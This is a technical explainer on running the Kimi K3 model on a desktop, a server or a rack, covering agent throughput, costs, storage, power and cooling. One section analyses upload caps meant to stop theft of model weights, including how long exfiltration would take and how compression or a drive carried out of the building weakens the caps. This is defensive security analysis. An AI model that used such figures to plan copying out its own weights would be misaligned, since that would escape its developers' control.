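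About 99% of the tokens in the recordings are earlier text that the server already has in its key-value cache and doesn't have to process again. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Benchmark Datasets* gives an example of a late step in a session, in which 234,900 tokens came from the cache and the model read 1,600 new ones and wrote 390. Dividing 74 million by 260,000 to get 286 days therefore overstates the time the desktop build would need for one session by a factor of several hundred.

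A fair estimate for the desktop counts only the new work in each request. The median request in the recordings produces 444 tokens, which take 143 seconds at 3.11 tokens per second. Processing 1,600 new input tokens uses nearly all the experts, so the machine must read almost all of the 1,560 GB, which takes about 17 seconds at 90 GB per second. At that rate, the session's 412 requests take about 18 hours. The actual time is probably longer, because some requests produce far more tokens than the median and generation slows as the text gets longer.

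Published server benchmarks for agents usually count every token in their throughput, including cached ones, as Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* states, so a server listed at 50,000 tokens per second may generate only a few hundred new tokens per second.

### How many agents each installation can run

SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* reports throughput at several speeds per user, measured by replaying the recorded coding sessions. These results give a rough estimate of five busy agents for a server with eight B300s running at 50 tokens per second per user. The median request has 142,016 input tokens and 444 output tokens. The output takes 9 seconds, and waiting for the first token and running the agent's tools take about 5 more, so a busy agent sends a request about every 14 seconds. The server handles 48,700 tokens per second at this speed, enough for one such request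 every 2.9 seconds.

| Speed for each agent, tokens per second | Whole server, total tokens per second | Agents kept busy |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 62,800 | About 9 |
| 50 | 48,700 | About 5 |
| 100 | 32,400 | About 2 |
| 200 | 16,200 | About 1 |

The last row can be checked against Morph's *InferenceX, explained*, which reuses SemiAnalysis's data. It lists a K3 agent running alone on B300s at 220 tokens per second, so the method seems about right.

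The count is only five, even with eight of the best accelerators on the market, because these agents have very long histories and never pause. Many more can be open at once if most of them are waiting for a person to reply. Agents with shorter histories also need much less capacity, and requests in Artificial Analysis's agent test average about 27,000 input tokens. However, the count could be too high because the recordings come from Claude, and K3.1 Pro may write more. Artificial Analysis found that it used 150 million output tokens on a set of tests where the median model used 87 million. The count could be off by a factor of two or three.

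For the 64-accelerator system, SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on GB200 NVL72* reports 4,579 tokens per second per chip at 50 tokens per second per user, and SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* reports 8,047 for the newer GB300 version. At these rates, 64 chips can serve between 30 and 50 busy agents. Throughput per chip is lower on the GB200 rack than on the B300 server, and only about a third higher on the GB300 rack. The rack's large advantage on K2.5 has not carried over to K3 in long agent sessions, at least with the software of August 2026.

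| Installation | Speed for each agent, tokens per second | Agents kept busy | Recorded-size sessions per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop build | 3 | 1 | About 1 |
| Eight-accelerator server | 50 | About 5 | About 57 |
| 64-accelerator system | 50 | 30 to 50 | 340 to 600 |

Running a second agent on the desktop would get very little extra work done, because the two agents would mostly use different experts and the machine would have to read both sets from slow memory.

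Data-centre hardware does not guarantee useful speed either. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison* puts the older H200 at 70 tokens per second per chip on agent sessions, including cached tokens. K3's original files need 16 of these chips, which together would complete one median request every two minutes, only slightly faster than the desktop build. This is partly a software problem. Quilici and colleagues note that neither Nvidia nor vLLM's maintainers have focused on tuning K3 for this generation of chips, so the speed could improve considerably.

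A hobbyist's machine can run one capable agent for someone who can wait a day for a result that a server delivers in two hours. Getting the output of a thousand agents working around the clock on long tasks would take roughly 900 to 1,700 current accelerators, depending on how fast each agent has to be. No choice of software settings would let a hobbyist's machine match that output.

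## Choosing a desktop, a server or a rack

The largest of the three installations costs several hundred times as much as the smallest, but all three can run some version of the example model.

| | Desktop build | Eight-accelerator server | 64-accelerator system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 48 GB on two cards, plus several hundred GB of Optane and RAM | 2,304 GB of HBM | 18,432 GB of HBM |
| Bandwidth, GB per second | 936 per card, about 60 for Optane, up to 205 for RAM | 64,000 in total | 512,000 in total |
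| Links between chips, GB per second | About 32 | About 900 | About 900 |
| Price in late 2026 | Probably several thousand dollars, second-hand | At least $300,000 | At least $2.4 million |
| Typical buyer | Anyone | A company or institute | A cloud company or very large firm |
| Result with Kimi K3 | 3 tokens per second for one user | About 5 busy agents | 30 to 50 busy agents |

The bandwidth and link figures are manufacturers' peak speeds. The two higher prices come from one rough estimate by the Chinese technology writer 快刀青衣 (2026). *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账* puts 64 accelerators at over $2.4 million, or about $37,500 each. Eight would cost $300,000 at that rate, and a complete server probably costs more.

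### The desktop build

A desktop can't hold K3 in fast memory, so the software splits the model by how often it uses each part. The attention layers and shared experts run on every token, so they belong on the graphics cards. These parts take about 29 GB at 4 bits, which leaves some room for the cache on two 24 GB cards. The other experts go into RAM, and any that don't fit stay on a drive.

For each token, the machine then needs 16 experts per layer, about 26 GB in K3's published files. The time to read them depends on where they are:

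| Where the experts are | GB per second | Time to read 26 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming card's own memory | 936 | 0.03 s |
| Server RAM with eight channels | 205 | 0.13 s |
| Ordinary desktop RAM | 90 | 0.3 s |
| Eight Optane modules | About 60 | 0.4 s |
| RAM, but copied to the card first | 32 | 0.8 s |
| Fast solid-state drive | 7 | 3.7 s |

A "1-bit" version of the model cuts all these times to about 40%.

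When an expert is in RAM, the machine can either copy it to the card or let the ordinary processor do the calculation. Using the processor is often faster, because the connection to the card is slower than the RAM. In *llama.cpp's MoE Cache on a 3060*, Bartlett (2026) tested this by running a 35-billion-parameter model on a 12 GB card with llama.cpp, a free program popular with hobbyists. The program's new expert cache raised the speed by only about 5%. When the processor also handled most of the experts missing from the cache, the model ran 1.48 times as fast as in Bartlett's best set-up without a cache.

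The default settings in llama.cpp can leave much of an expensive card's memory unused. In *Nineteen gigabytes of my 3090 sat empty. The 3060 kept up* (2026), Bartlett reports that llama.cpp put only 5.4 GB of a 177-billion-parameter model on a 24 GB card, and a cheaper card was just as fast. Changing one setting filled the larger card and raised its speed by 34 to 40%.

The Optane build gives some idea of how much each step speeds up K3. Tom's Hardware's *Homelabber uses second-gen Optane memory sticks* (2026) describes the machine in early November, when it had a 40-core processor and no graphics card and ran a 1-bit version at 0.85 tokens per second. Two weeks later, what appears to be the same machine had two RTX 3090 cards and nearly half the model in RAM, and Downing reports that it ran at 3.11 tokens per second. The move to RAM accounts for a 41% gain, so if nothing else changed, the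 cards raised the speed from 0.85 to about 2.2. This is plausible because the cards can read the parts of the model that are always used about 15 times as fast as Optane can.

Newer components seem to add little. 0dev's *First Kimi K3 benchmark on home lab achieves 4 tokens per second* summarises a user's report of running a 2-bit version on 768 GB of current-generation RAM and two RTX 5090 cards. The standard speed test crashed on this machine, so the generation speed of 4 tokens per second is approximate. The machine read prompts at 50 to 70 tokens per second. At that rate, it would take 34 to 47 minutes to read a coding agent's median request of 142,016 input tokens if none of them were cached.

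Another option is to combine several small computers. AMD's *How to Run a One Trillion-Parameter LLM Locally* (2026) describes a cluster of four desktops with AMD processors. Each has 128 GB of memory, and a Linux setting lets the graphics chip use 120 GB of it, for a total of 480 GB. AMD ran a 375 GB, 2-bit version of Kimi K2.5, an earlier model with one trillion parameters. The model produced 9.45 tokens per second at first and 8.30 after 8,192 tokens of text. Processing prompts was a bigger problem, since the first token took 40 seconds to appear after a 4,096-token prompt and four minutes after a 16,384-token prompt. These are a manufacturer's results on a set-up it had tuned carefully.

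The link between AMD's computers carries only about 0.6 GB per second, roughly 1/400 of their memory bandwidth. This is enough for one user because each computer holds complete layers and passes on only an intermediate result of some tens of kilobytes per token. The computers have to take turns, so four of them have four times the memory of one but run at roughly the same speed. Office computers with enough memory between them could probably run a large model in the same way for one person willing to wait.

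The cheapest method keeps most of the experts on a solid-state drive and reads them as needed for each token. Willison (2026) collected several such experiments in March 2026. One person ran Kimi K2.5 on a laptop with 96 GB of RAM, another reached about 1.7 tokens per second on an Apple computer with 128 GB, and a third ran a 397-billion-parameter model on an iPhone at 0.6 tokens per second. K3 uses about three times as many parameters per token as K2.5, and hobbyists have since run it this way on a 64 GB laptop at about one token every three seconds. At that speed, a 500-word answer would take over half an hour, which is too slow for nearly any practical purpose.

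### The eight-accelerator server

A server with eight 288 GB accelerators is the smallest ordinary machine that runs K3 quickly at full quality. vLLM's recipe requires at least 1,680 GB of accelerator memory, and this server has 2,304 GB.

A company can order such a server from a regular manufacturer such as Dell, whose *Kimi K3* page lists its XE9780 server with Nvidia B300s as compatible. Location can be an obstacle, because Nvidia's Blackwell systems, which include the B300, fall under both US export controls and Chinese import controls, according to Ferreira (2026) in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*.

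Much of the server's advantage over a group of separate computers comes from its internal links. The eight accelerators have to exchange results 372 times in each pass through the model. When the server writes an answer, each exchange is tiny and only the delay matters. When it reads a long prompt, the amount of data matters too. K3 represents each token between layers as 7,168 numbers, and each accelerator keeps its own eighth of the result and sends the rest. For 32,768 prompt tokens, this gives up to:

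- 32,768 tokens × 7,168 numbers × 2 bytes × 7/8 = 0.41 GB per exchange
- 0.41 GB × 372 exchanges = about 150 GB per accelerator

| Link | GB per second | Time to send 150 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Inside one Nvidia server | 900 | 0.2 s |
| Data-centre network, 400 gigabits per second | 50 | 3 s |
| Ethernet of the kind AMD used | 0.6 | 4 minutes |

Eight B300s take roughly 0.3 seconds to do the arithmetic for these tokens. Communication over the internal links takes less time than the arithmetic. Over the data-centre network it takes about ten times as long, so the accelerators are idle most of the time.

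A simulation supports the same conclusion. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026) modelled K3 with 192 combinations of server layout, network and method of dividing the model. Communication took 89.4% of the time on average. The slowest combination took 3.55 seconds and the fastest 0.23. The average includes some poor combinations, so a well-planned server should do considerably better.

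### Why Moonshot recommends 64 accelerators

Moonshot recommends 64 accelerators for efficiency. The rental company Hyperstack attributes the efficiency gain to having more accelerators share fast links. In its deployment guide, NVIDIA runs one copy of K3 on 16 or 32 accelerators, depending on the accelerator type, while Google Cloud recommends racks that link 72.

Long texts are probably the clearest case for the larger system. After the usual 10% reserve, the memory left for the cache is:

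- eight accelerators: 2,074 − 1,560 = about 510 GB
- 64 accelerators: 16,589 − 1,560 = about 15,000 GB

The larger system has eight times as many accelerators as the server but about 29 times as much room for the cache, because it stores the weights only once. A million-token conversation takes about 29 GB of cache, so the server can hold about 17 such conversations and the 64-accelerator system about 500. Both numbers are upper limits, since some ways of dividing the model require extra copies of the cache or of some weights.

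The second reason is the number of users. As vLLM's developers explain, splitting every layer across the accelerators gives each user quick answers but leaves little usable memory for the cache. Spreading whole experts across many accelerators serves more people, but a slow network then limits how fast each answer arrives. Fast links throughout the system reduce this tradeoff. A larger system can also process prompts and generate answers on separate accelerators, so one user's long prompt needn't hold up everyone else. vLLM's developers tested a layout with eight accelerators for prompts and 16 for answers.

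Speed for a single user is a much weaker reason to choose a larger system. On 16 accelerators, vLLM produced 118 tokens per second for one user, only slightly more than the 105 that OpenZeka measured on eight. Speculative decoding raised vLLM's figure to 370, but a smaller server can use it too. The technique helps more with predictable text because the small model guesses it more accurately. Each pass yielded about 4.7 tokens for code and 2.6 for creative writing.

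### Memory prices and used parts

Models as large as K3 add to the demand for memory. Martindale (2026), in *Kimi K3 rocks the AI industry*, expects memory makers to be the big winners however well the model does.

Rising memory prices affect the desktop build more than the other two, because memory is a large part of its cost. This may be why hobbyists have turned to Optane, which Intel no longer makes. Tom's Hardware's *768GB of cheap Intel Optane DIMM memory sticks* describes a builder who bought it used and fairly cheaply. The supply can only shrink, so a build that is affordable now may be hard to copy in a year.

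Used hardware is an even better deal for small models. *Three 'e-waste' Nvidia V100s hit 100 tokens per second* (Downing, 2026) describes a $1,042 computer with three old data-centre accelerators that runs a 35-billion-parameter model at about 100 tokens per second. A $5,399 Mac Studio was slightly faster on short texts but slower on texts of 64,000 tokens or more.

### Buying or renting

For ordinary office use, an online service is far cheaper than a server or a rack. Suppose twenty people each send 50 requests a day, with 2,000 tokens of input and 670 of output per request. At Moonshot's prices for K3.1 Pro, this costs about $11 a day, or $2,700 a year. An eight-accelerator server would cost more than a hundred times the annual figure to buy. Coding agents use far more tokens, which narrows the gap, but few offices would use enough to close it.

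Someone who wants to choose the weights and software can rent servers instead. Hyperstack ran K3 on four servers for $64 an hour at spot prices, which are low because the company can take the machines back at short notice. Renting them only during office hours would cost about $11,000 a month.

Buying pays off only if the hardware is busy most of the time. SemiAnalysis estimates that running K3 on a GB200 rack costs $0.11 per million tokens at the largest cloud companies' prices, or about $1.80 per accelerator per hour. At that rate, $37,500 rents one accelerator for nearly 21,000 hours, which is 2.4 years of continuous use or about ten years of office hours. Smaller customers probably pay more to rent, but buyers also pay for electricity, repairs and staff.

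Privacy and control are usually better reasons to buy. An organisation that owns its machine can keep confidential text on its premises, and no provider can switch the model off.

| Main need | Budget | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Low cost, no confidential data | A few dollars a day | Online service |
| Privacy and speed, and a small model is good enough | $1,000 to $6,000 | Desktop with a model of about 30 billion parameters |
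| Privacy and a very large model for one patient user | Several thousand dollars | Desktop build with a compressed model |
| Control of the model for a trial or a short project | About $64 an hour | Rented servers |
| Privacy, full quality and good speed for an office | $300,000 or more | Eight-accelerator server |
| Hundreds of users, very long texts or dozens of busy agents | $2.4 million or more | 64-accelerator system |

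### Common buying mistakes

One mistake is to buy enough memory but link the servers with a slow network. vLLM's recipe for two H200 servers requires InfiniBand, a very fast type of data-centre network. With ordinary office Ethernet, the same servers could keep a user waiting minutes on every long prompt. The network can be a large expense by itself, so it belongs in the original quote.

Chips slow themselves down when they get too hot (thermal throttling), so a machine that does well in a five-minute test may be much slower after an hour. A better test is to run it at full load for several hours in the room where it will stay. Heat can also damage hardware. The builder of the Optane machine warns that heat from the Optane modules can burn out the RAM next to them, and calls active cooling "mandatory".

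The third mistake is to buy exactly enough memory for today's model. AMD published its guide in February 2026, and K3 came out five months later. Unsloth's smallest version of K3 takes 594 GB, while AMD's four computers have 480 GB between them. Their memory is soldered in, so the owner would have to buy at least one more computer, and realistically two. The 768 GB Optane machine that ran K2.5 can fit only a 1-bit or 2-bit version of K3. 快刀青衣 reports that hobbyists squeezed the earlier Kimi K2 onto a single Mac Studio, but that K3 is too big for one.

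## Storing, loading and moving the model

HBM and RAM lose their contents when the power is off, so the model is kept in storage and loaded back into memory when the machine restarts. Storage is the cheapest part of a large installation, since Kimi K3 fits on a single drive that anyone can buy. But the size of the weights determines how long a restart or a download takes, and a large size can make a secret model harder to steal.

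### What the owner must keep

The weights take up nearly all the space. A copy of K3 on Hugging Face has 96 weight files, most of them about 17 GB, and 22 small files, including a 7 KB configuration file. On the Hugging Face page for a related model, *Kimi K2.7 Code*, the largest supporting files are a 24 MB index of the weights and a 3 MB file for turning text into tokens.

| What to keep | Rough size | Can the owner replace it? |
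|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1,560 GB | Yes, by downloading them again |
| Operating system and the program that runs the model | 20 to 50 GB | Yes |
| Configuration and other small files | Under 0.1 GB | Yes, except the owner's own settings |
| An agent's notes and task records | About 3 MB per long session | No |
| Logs on a busy server | 0.2 to 19 GB per day | No |

The size of the agent's records and logs depends on how much text they hold. A token is three quarters of a word, and an English word takes about six bytes with its space, so a token takes about 4.5 bytes. A conversation that fills K3's entire context window of 1,048,576 tokens is 4.7 MB of text, about the size of one phone photo. The weights take as much space as 330,000 such conversations.

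The coding sessions SemiAnalysis recorded average 74 million tokens, but about 99% of that is earlier text the agent resends with each request. The new text is about 740,000 tokens, or 3.3 MB. The files an agent works on can be much larger than its notes, particularly if they include images or video.

Logs are small only if the software doesn't save text repeated between requests. A server that completes 57 of these sessions a day produces about 190 MB of new text. If it logs every request in full, it writes 333 MB per session, or 19 GB a day, and the logs take up more space than the weights in under three months. An owner who must keep records for an auditor should check how the software logs requests before buying drives.

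The records also have to be complete. According to K3's model card on Hugging Face, developers should send back the model's earlier reasoning and its instructions to other programs, as well as its answers. An owner who saves only the answers may be unable to resume an interrupted task properly. Saving the key-value cache is optional, because the machine can rebuild it from the text. A saved cache makes resuming faster but takes up about 6,000 times as much space as the text.

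A 4 TB drive is enough for K3, a replacement model of the same size, the software and a year of compact logs. It needs room for both models because most owners will want to test a new version before deleting the old one.

### Loading the weights after a restart

Unless it runs the model directly from the drive, a machine has to copy all the weights into memory before it can answer anything. The time this takes is the size of the files divided by the speed of the slowest part of the route:

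| Source of the files | GB per second | Kimi K3, 1,560 GB | Small model, 16 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast solid-state drive | 7 | 4 minutes | 2 seconds |
| Slower solid-state drive | 1 | 26 minutes | 16 seconds |
| Hard disk | 0.2 | 2 hours 10 minutes | 80 seconds |
| Network, 10 gigabits per second | 1.25 | 21 minutes | 13 seconds |
| Network, 1 gigabit per second | 0.125 | 3.5 hours | 2 minutes |
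| Network, 100 megabits per second | 0.0125 | 35 hours | 21 minutes |

These are typical round figures for the equipment. Loading is usually slower in practice because the software must also divide the weights among the accelerators and prepare them for use.

A two-second power cut can therefore put a server out of action for four minutes or for over two hours, depending on its drives. Two hours may be tolerable for an office assistant, but a hard disk is a false economy in a system that people rely on around the clock, since fast drives cost very little next to $300,000 of accelerators.

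Agents take longer to recover because the machine also has to reprocess their histories. This takes seconds on an eight-accelerator server, but a typical coding history can take more than half an hour on a desktop, so a faster drive there would shorten only part of the delay.

### Second copies and checksums

RAND, a research institute that advises the US government, includes regular backups of model weights, kept in secure locations, in its list of security controls. For an open-weight model, a backup mainly saves time. If the only drive fails, the owner has to download 1.56 TB again, which takes about 3.5 hours at 1 gigabit per second or a day and a half at 100 megabits per second. The download site may also have removed the files by then. For a private model, a backup may be the only protection against permanent loss, but it is also another copy that somebody could steal.

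The agent's records need a backup more than the weights do, because nobody else has them. They are small enough to copy every few minutes.

A large download can arrive damaged, and somebody could also have tampered with the files. Operators check for both by comparing each file's checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents, with the one the developer published. Changing even one bit of the file changes the code. One processor core can typically check 1 to 2 GB per second, so checking K3 takes 13 to 26 minutes, or less if several cores share the work. If one of the 17 GB files fails, the operator has to download only that file again, which takes a little over two minutes at 1 gigabit per second.

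If a site's checksums match those of the published model, an auditor can be almost certain that the site has exactly that model. The auditor learns very little from a mismatch, because any compressed or retrained version of the model also has different checksums.

### Moving the weights over a network

Network speeds are in bits and file sizes in bytes, so the calculation needs a factor of eight:

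transfer time, in seconds = size in GB × 8 ÷ speed in gigabits per second

For K3 at 1 gigabit per second, this gives 1,560 × 8 ÷ 1 = 12,480 seconds, or about 3.5 hours. Omitting the 8, which converts bytes to bits, gives 26 minutes, an error plausible enough to go unnoticed in a recovery plan.

Uploading the files can take much longer than downloading them, because many home and small-office connections have slower upload speeds. At 20 megabits per second, uploading K3 takes about a week, so carrying it across town on a drive is often quicker.

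### Limiting outgoing data

Slow transfers inconvenience an owner, but they can help a laboratory keep its weights secret. Greenblatt made an early case for this use in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024). Model weights are very large, while most secrets worth stealing, such as emails or source code, are small. If a laboratory strictly limits the total data leaving its servers, even an attacker with complete control of those servers may be unable to get the weights out.

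Anthropic adopted a version of this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary" controls on egress bandwidth, the rate at which data can leave the secure systems that hold the weights. Security systems can block outgoing traffic if its volume looks unusual. Anthropic gave no figure for the limit, but expected to lower it over time until copying the weights undetected would be very difficult. It also wrote that it might eventually have to keep the weights on networks with no outside connection. A shorter announcement, *Activating ASL3 protections*, says that many of the other new controls are common practice at security-conscious companies, but that this one is more specific to protecting weights.

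How well a cap works depends on how much data has to leave for legitimate reasons. Suppose an eight-accelerator server runs a secret model the size of K3. With 64 users, it writes about 1,800 tokens per second, which is 156 million tokens or 0.7 GB of text a day. A cap of 1 GB a day would let all of this through, and copying the weights would take:

- with no cap, at 1 gigabit per second: 3.5 hours
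- with the cap: 1,560 GB ÷ 1 GB per day = 1,560 days, or more than four years

Even the four-year estimate assumes that the thief can use the whole allowance. A busy server has only 0.3 GB a day to spare, and taking more would delay users' answers, which somebody would probably notice.

The cap works much less well for a company with a thousand such servers, because the amount of legitimate text grows with the number of users while the model stays the same size. The company's users need about 700 GB of text a day, so the total allowance might be 1,000 GB, and an attacker could copy out the weights in a day and a half. *SC 7.10*, a piece of security guidance for highly protected models, requires the laboratory to use other controls unless the model is substantially larger than the outputs that have to leave. It also calls for hardware to enforce the limit, so that the cap holds even if nobody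 detects the attack.

A large company can lower its cap on outgoing data by compressing the text it sends. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, which has two co-authors at Anthropic, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) compressed text by running the same small language model at each end of the connection. Both copies predict the next token, and the sender transmits only enough information to identify the actual one, which takes very few bits when the prediction is good. This reduced text from chatbot conversations to about a tenth of its size without loss. In the example, the company could then lower its cap to 100 GB a day, and copying the weights would take 16 days instead of one and a half. But the method is fragile, because tiny numerical differences between the two machines can make the text unreadable.

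Rinberg and colleagues also tested a far stricter limit. A small model outside the secure area drafts an answer and asks the large model inside ten yes-or-no questions about it, so only ten bits have to leave. On problems that the small model had failed and a larger one could solve, this corrected 23% to 72% of the answers on easier tests and 7% to 38% on harder ones. These figures overstate how well the method works, because the large model was given the correct answers and much of the improvement came from the small model checking its own work. On one set of school mathematics problems, the small model corrected 19% by answering its own questions and 23% with the large model's help. Ordinary compression looks much closer to practical use than this method.

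*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes upload limits as one of the most straightforward and effective defences against theft of a model's weights. Compressing the weights weakens this defence because a thief has less data to copy. Images and video need far more outgoing data than text, so the paper suggests putting the language model on separate servers from the ones that assemble and send the final output. The strict limit can then apply to the language model's text alone.

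A cap limits only what leaves through the internet connection, and *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* points out that weights can also leave a data centre on a drive carried out the front door. Anthropic's rule that a second person must approve any employee's access to the weights helps with this second route. Its May 2025 protections were not designed to stop the most capable attackers, such as governments that target the company specifically or insiders with regular access to the weights.

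Limits on outgoing data cannot protect weights that are already public, such as those of Kimi K3.1 Pro, because anyone who downloaded them can pass them on. The remaining controls are mostly legal. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, notes that K3's licence requires large companies that sell access to models to make a separate agreement with Moonshot, but the licence does not make the weights any slower to copy.

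### Why deletion is hard to prove

An owner can delete a model in seconds, but it is much harder to prove to someone else that no copy remains. An inspector can confirm that a particular drive is empty, but would have to know about every drive that ever held the model to confirm that it is gone. Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, so the original doesn't show whether other copies were made.

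Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that verifying the deletion of a model is especially hard when it is newly trained, because ordinary training creates many copies before anyone orders a deletion. The developer spreads instances of the model across many accelerators and regularly saves checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights that let training resume after a failure. Tamper-proof logs of the whole process would help, but someone with access to the hardware might still extract the weights by measuring its physical behaviour. The developer, whose claims the inspector is trying to check, would find this much easier than an outsider would.

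Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem and concludes that governments worried about a dangerous model should prevent its training. Once the model exists, they would have to monitor the hardware that could run it, which is much harder because training may take 10,000 to 100,000 accelerators and running the model takes only a few. The argument is strongest between rival states, since each would assume the other had kept a copy. When a company deletes a customer's private model under a contract, the standard of proof is lower, and access records and a signed statement may be enough.

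Even perfect proof that a site had deleted every copy of an open-weight model would give an inspector little assurance, because the site could download the model again. Over an ordinary 1-gigabit connection, it could have K3.1 Pro back the same afternoon.

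## Electricity, cooling and backup power

While running, the desktop build draws about as much power as a microwave oven. The eight-accelerator server draws about as much as a dozen average American homes, and the 64-accelerator system about as much as a hundred. Nearly all of this electricity becomes heat that a cooling system has to remove. If mains power fails, the system can run only as long as its batteries and fuel last, which matters to an owner who wants to keep it on and to anyone who needs to turn it off.

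### Power draw

NVIDIA's DGX B300, a server of this type, draws 14.5 kW, with a maximum of 15 kW, according to its data sheet. The accelerators use about 8.8 kW, at 1.1 kW each. Processors, memory, network cards and fans use the rest.

Manufacturers sell the next size up as a rack of 72 accelerators. The server maker Supermicro (2026) lists an operating power of 132 to 140 kW for the version with 288 GB accelerators. A proportional share for 64 accelerators is 117 to 124 kW. Eight separate servers with 64 accelerators in total would draw 116 kW, so 120 kW is a reasonable estimate for the 64-accelerator system.

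The desktop build has no data sheet, so this estimate adds up the power draw of its parts. Nvidia rates the RTX 3090 at 350 W, or 700 W for two. A 40-core server processor can use around 250 W, and the memory, board and fans perhaps 150 W. The total is 1.1 kW with everything at full power. That should rarely happen, because the cards spend much of their time waiting for slow memory, so 0.8 kW is a reasonable working figure.

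As a rule of thumb, current data-centre hardware needs 1.8 kW per accelerator, which matches the DGX B300. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger Meta site that also uses 1.8 kW per accelerator, running 83,000 of them on 150 MW, including cooling, storage and networking.

Lower estimates usually leave something out. 快刀青衣 gives nearly 45 kW for 64 accelerators, which allows 700 W per card but nothing for the rest of the machine. Newer hardware needs more power than the rule suggests. Nvidia has published no power figure for a rack of its Vera Rubin accelerators, but *Workload-Static Optical Circuit Switching For Scalable LLM Inference Decode* (2026) uses an estimate of 220 kW, or about 3 kW per accelerator.

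### Rated and measured draw

A machine's power rating is close to the most it can draw, and it usually draws less. Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, measured a server with eight H100s during training. The server peaked at 8.4 kW, 18% below its rating of 10.2 kW, even with the accelerators almost fully utilized.

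Inference gives a similar result. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026), a machine with four H100s ran a 70-billion-parameter model. Its processors and accelerators have a combined rating of 3.52 kW, but their power draw levelled off at about 2.8 kW, or 80% of that rating, however many requests arrived. When idle, they still used about 0.42 kW.

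The 80% figure is an average. Zand, Nguyen and Runesha (2026), in *Matching Workloads to Blackwell*, ran image models on newer accelerators and measured power draw from 36% to 97% of the rating. The low figures came from programs that left the chip idle between many small calculations. A model that keeps the chip busy can bring power draw nearly up to the rating.

Operators need the rating to choose cables, a UPS and a generator, which must all handle the peak load, and the measured draw to estimate electricity bills and fuel use. For the eight-accelerator server, 80% of the rating is 11.6 kW.

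Some common ways of measuring power draw are misleading. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), Nvidia's standard monitoring program takes readings too slowly to catch short peaks. Ardestani and colleagues found that readings from the rack's power supplies were consistently too high, so Meta relies on sensors in the electrical panels. An auditor should also prefer a meter on the supply line.

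An owner who is short of power can limit how much each accelerator draws, often with little loss of speed. On Meta's accelerators, lowering the limit from 1,200 W to 1,000 W left memory bandwidth unchanged, while lowering it to 800 W reduced bandwidth by 15%. The speed of writing an answer depends mostly on memory bandwidth, so a 1,000 W limit should hardly affect it, though long prompts would take longer to process. Reducing the limit by 200 W on 64 such accelerators would save nearly 13 kW.

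A small installation can use more energy per answer than a large one. The desktop build draws 0.8 kW to produce 3.11 tokens per second, so a 500-word answer takes about 48 watt-hours. A server that generates 1,800 tokens per second for 64 users needs about 1.5 watt-hours for the same answer, mostly because it batches their requests.

### Adding cooling and comparing with a house

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) measures a data centre's overhead by dividing the power the whole site uses by the power its computing equipment uses. *Token Arena* (2026) uses default values between 1.10 and 1.30, with 1.15 for a recent Nvidia accelerator. Meta planned 0.3 MW of cooling and other mechanical equipment for every 2.7 MW of computing, which gives a PUE of 1.11. Nvidia writes that cooling has historically taken up to 40% of a data centre's electricity, and a site at 40% would have a PUE of at least 1.67.

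Cooling is less efficient in an office or home, where an ordinary air conditioner uses roughly 1 kW to remove 3 kW of heat, adding about a third to the hardware's power use. The table uses that one-third figure for the two smaller installations and a PUE of 1.15 for the largest.

| | Desktop build | Eight-accelerator server | 64-accelerator system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | About 0.8 kW | 14.5 kW | About 120 kW |
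| With cooling | About 1.1 kW | About 19 kW | About 140 kW |
| Supply needed | Wall socket | Dedicated 200–240 V circuits | Three-phase commercial supply |
| Computing for a year without a break | 7,000 kWh | 127,000 kWh | 1,050,000 kWh |
| Equivalent in average American homes | 0.7 | 12 | 100 |
| Equivalent in average European homes | 2 | 36 | 300 |

The last two rows assume about 10,500 kWh a year for an American home and 3,500 kWh for a European one.

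An American wall socket supplies up to 1.8 kW, or about 1.4 kW for a load that runs for hours. A European one supplies up to about 3.7 kW. The desktop build can run on either, although an air conditioner on the same American circuit could trip the breaker.

The server needs more power than an ordinary socket can supply, but some houses could run it. A modern American home often has a 200-ampere supply at 240 volts, which is 48 kW. The server and its cooling would take about 40% of that, so an electrician could install it in a garage. The supply would be too small in many European homes, which have only 6 to 12 kW, and in a normal Chinese home, which 快刀青衣 puts at 8 to 12 kW.

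An ordinary house cannot supply the largest system, which draws 140 kW. This requires about 200 amperes on each phase of a 400-volt supply, which is more typical of a supermarket or a small factory. Getting such a connection can take months if the local network has no spare capacity.

Electricity costs much less than the server. At $0.15 per kWh, running the server and its cooling around the clock costs about $25,000 a year, while buying the server costs at least $300,000.

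### Removing the heat

A computer does no lasting mechanical work, so practically all the electricity it draws becomes heat. NVIDIA's data sheet lists the server's heat output in BTU per hour, the unit air-conditioning engineers use. The figure is 49,476 BTU per hour, or 14.5 kW, since one kilowatt equals 3,412 BTU per hour.

The desktop build gives off about as much heat as a small electric heater, and an open window or a domestic air conditioner can remove that heat. The server needs its own room with at least four or five times the cooling of a typical portable air conditioner.

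Its fans move about 1,500 cubic feet of air per minute, or 0.7 cubic metres per second. The rise in air temperature is:

temperature rise = heat in kW ÷ (airflow in m³ per second × 1.2)

Warming a cubic metre of air by 1 °C takes roughly 1.2 kilojoules, so the server heats the air passing through it by 14.5 ÷ (0.7 × 1.2), or about 17 °C. Air that enters at 25 °C leaves at about 42 °C. NVIDIA allows intake air of up to 30 °C, so the room's layout must keep the hot exhaust from flowing back to the front of the machine. A powerful air conditioner may not prevent this if it is in the wrong place.

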